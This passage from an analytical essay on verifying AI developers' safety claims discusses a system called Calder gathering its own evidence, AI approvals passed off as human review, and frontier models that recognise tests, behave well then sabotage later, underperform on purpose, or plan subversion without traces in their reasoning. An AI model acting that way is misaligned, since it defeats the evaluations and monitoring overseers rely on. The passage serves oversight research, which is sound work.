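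Calder also collects most of the evidence itself. If it counted approval by a second AI model as review, or if human reviewers approved changes without reading them, it could still report that reviewers had checked every change. The best protection is to let outsiders compare the reports with the original records. Resident evaluators could sample 100 changes, find out who approved each one and ask what that person checked.

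Comparing records doesn't help with a system that behaves differently during a test. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. A system might behave well in Calder's January tests and sabotage an experiment in June. It might also deliberately underperform in the research evaluations.

This makes records of ordinary work more informative than staged tests, which is why Apollo's examination of internal use at OpenAI is valuable. But the quality of those records depends on the monitoring that produced them, so the most important of Apollo's four claims is the one about whether a model's reasoning would reveal subversion. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving any sign in its reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use is weak evidence that it made none.
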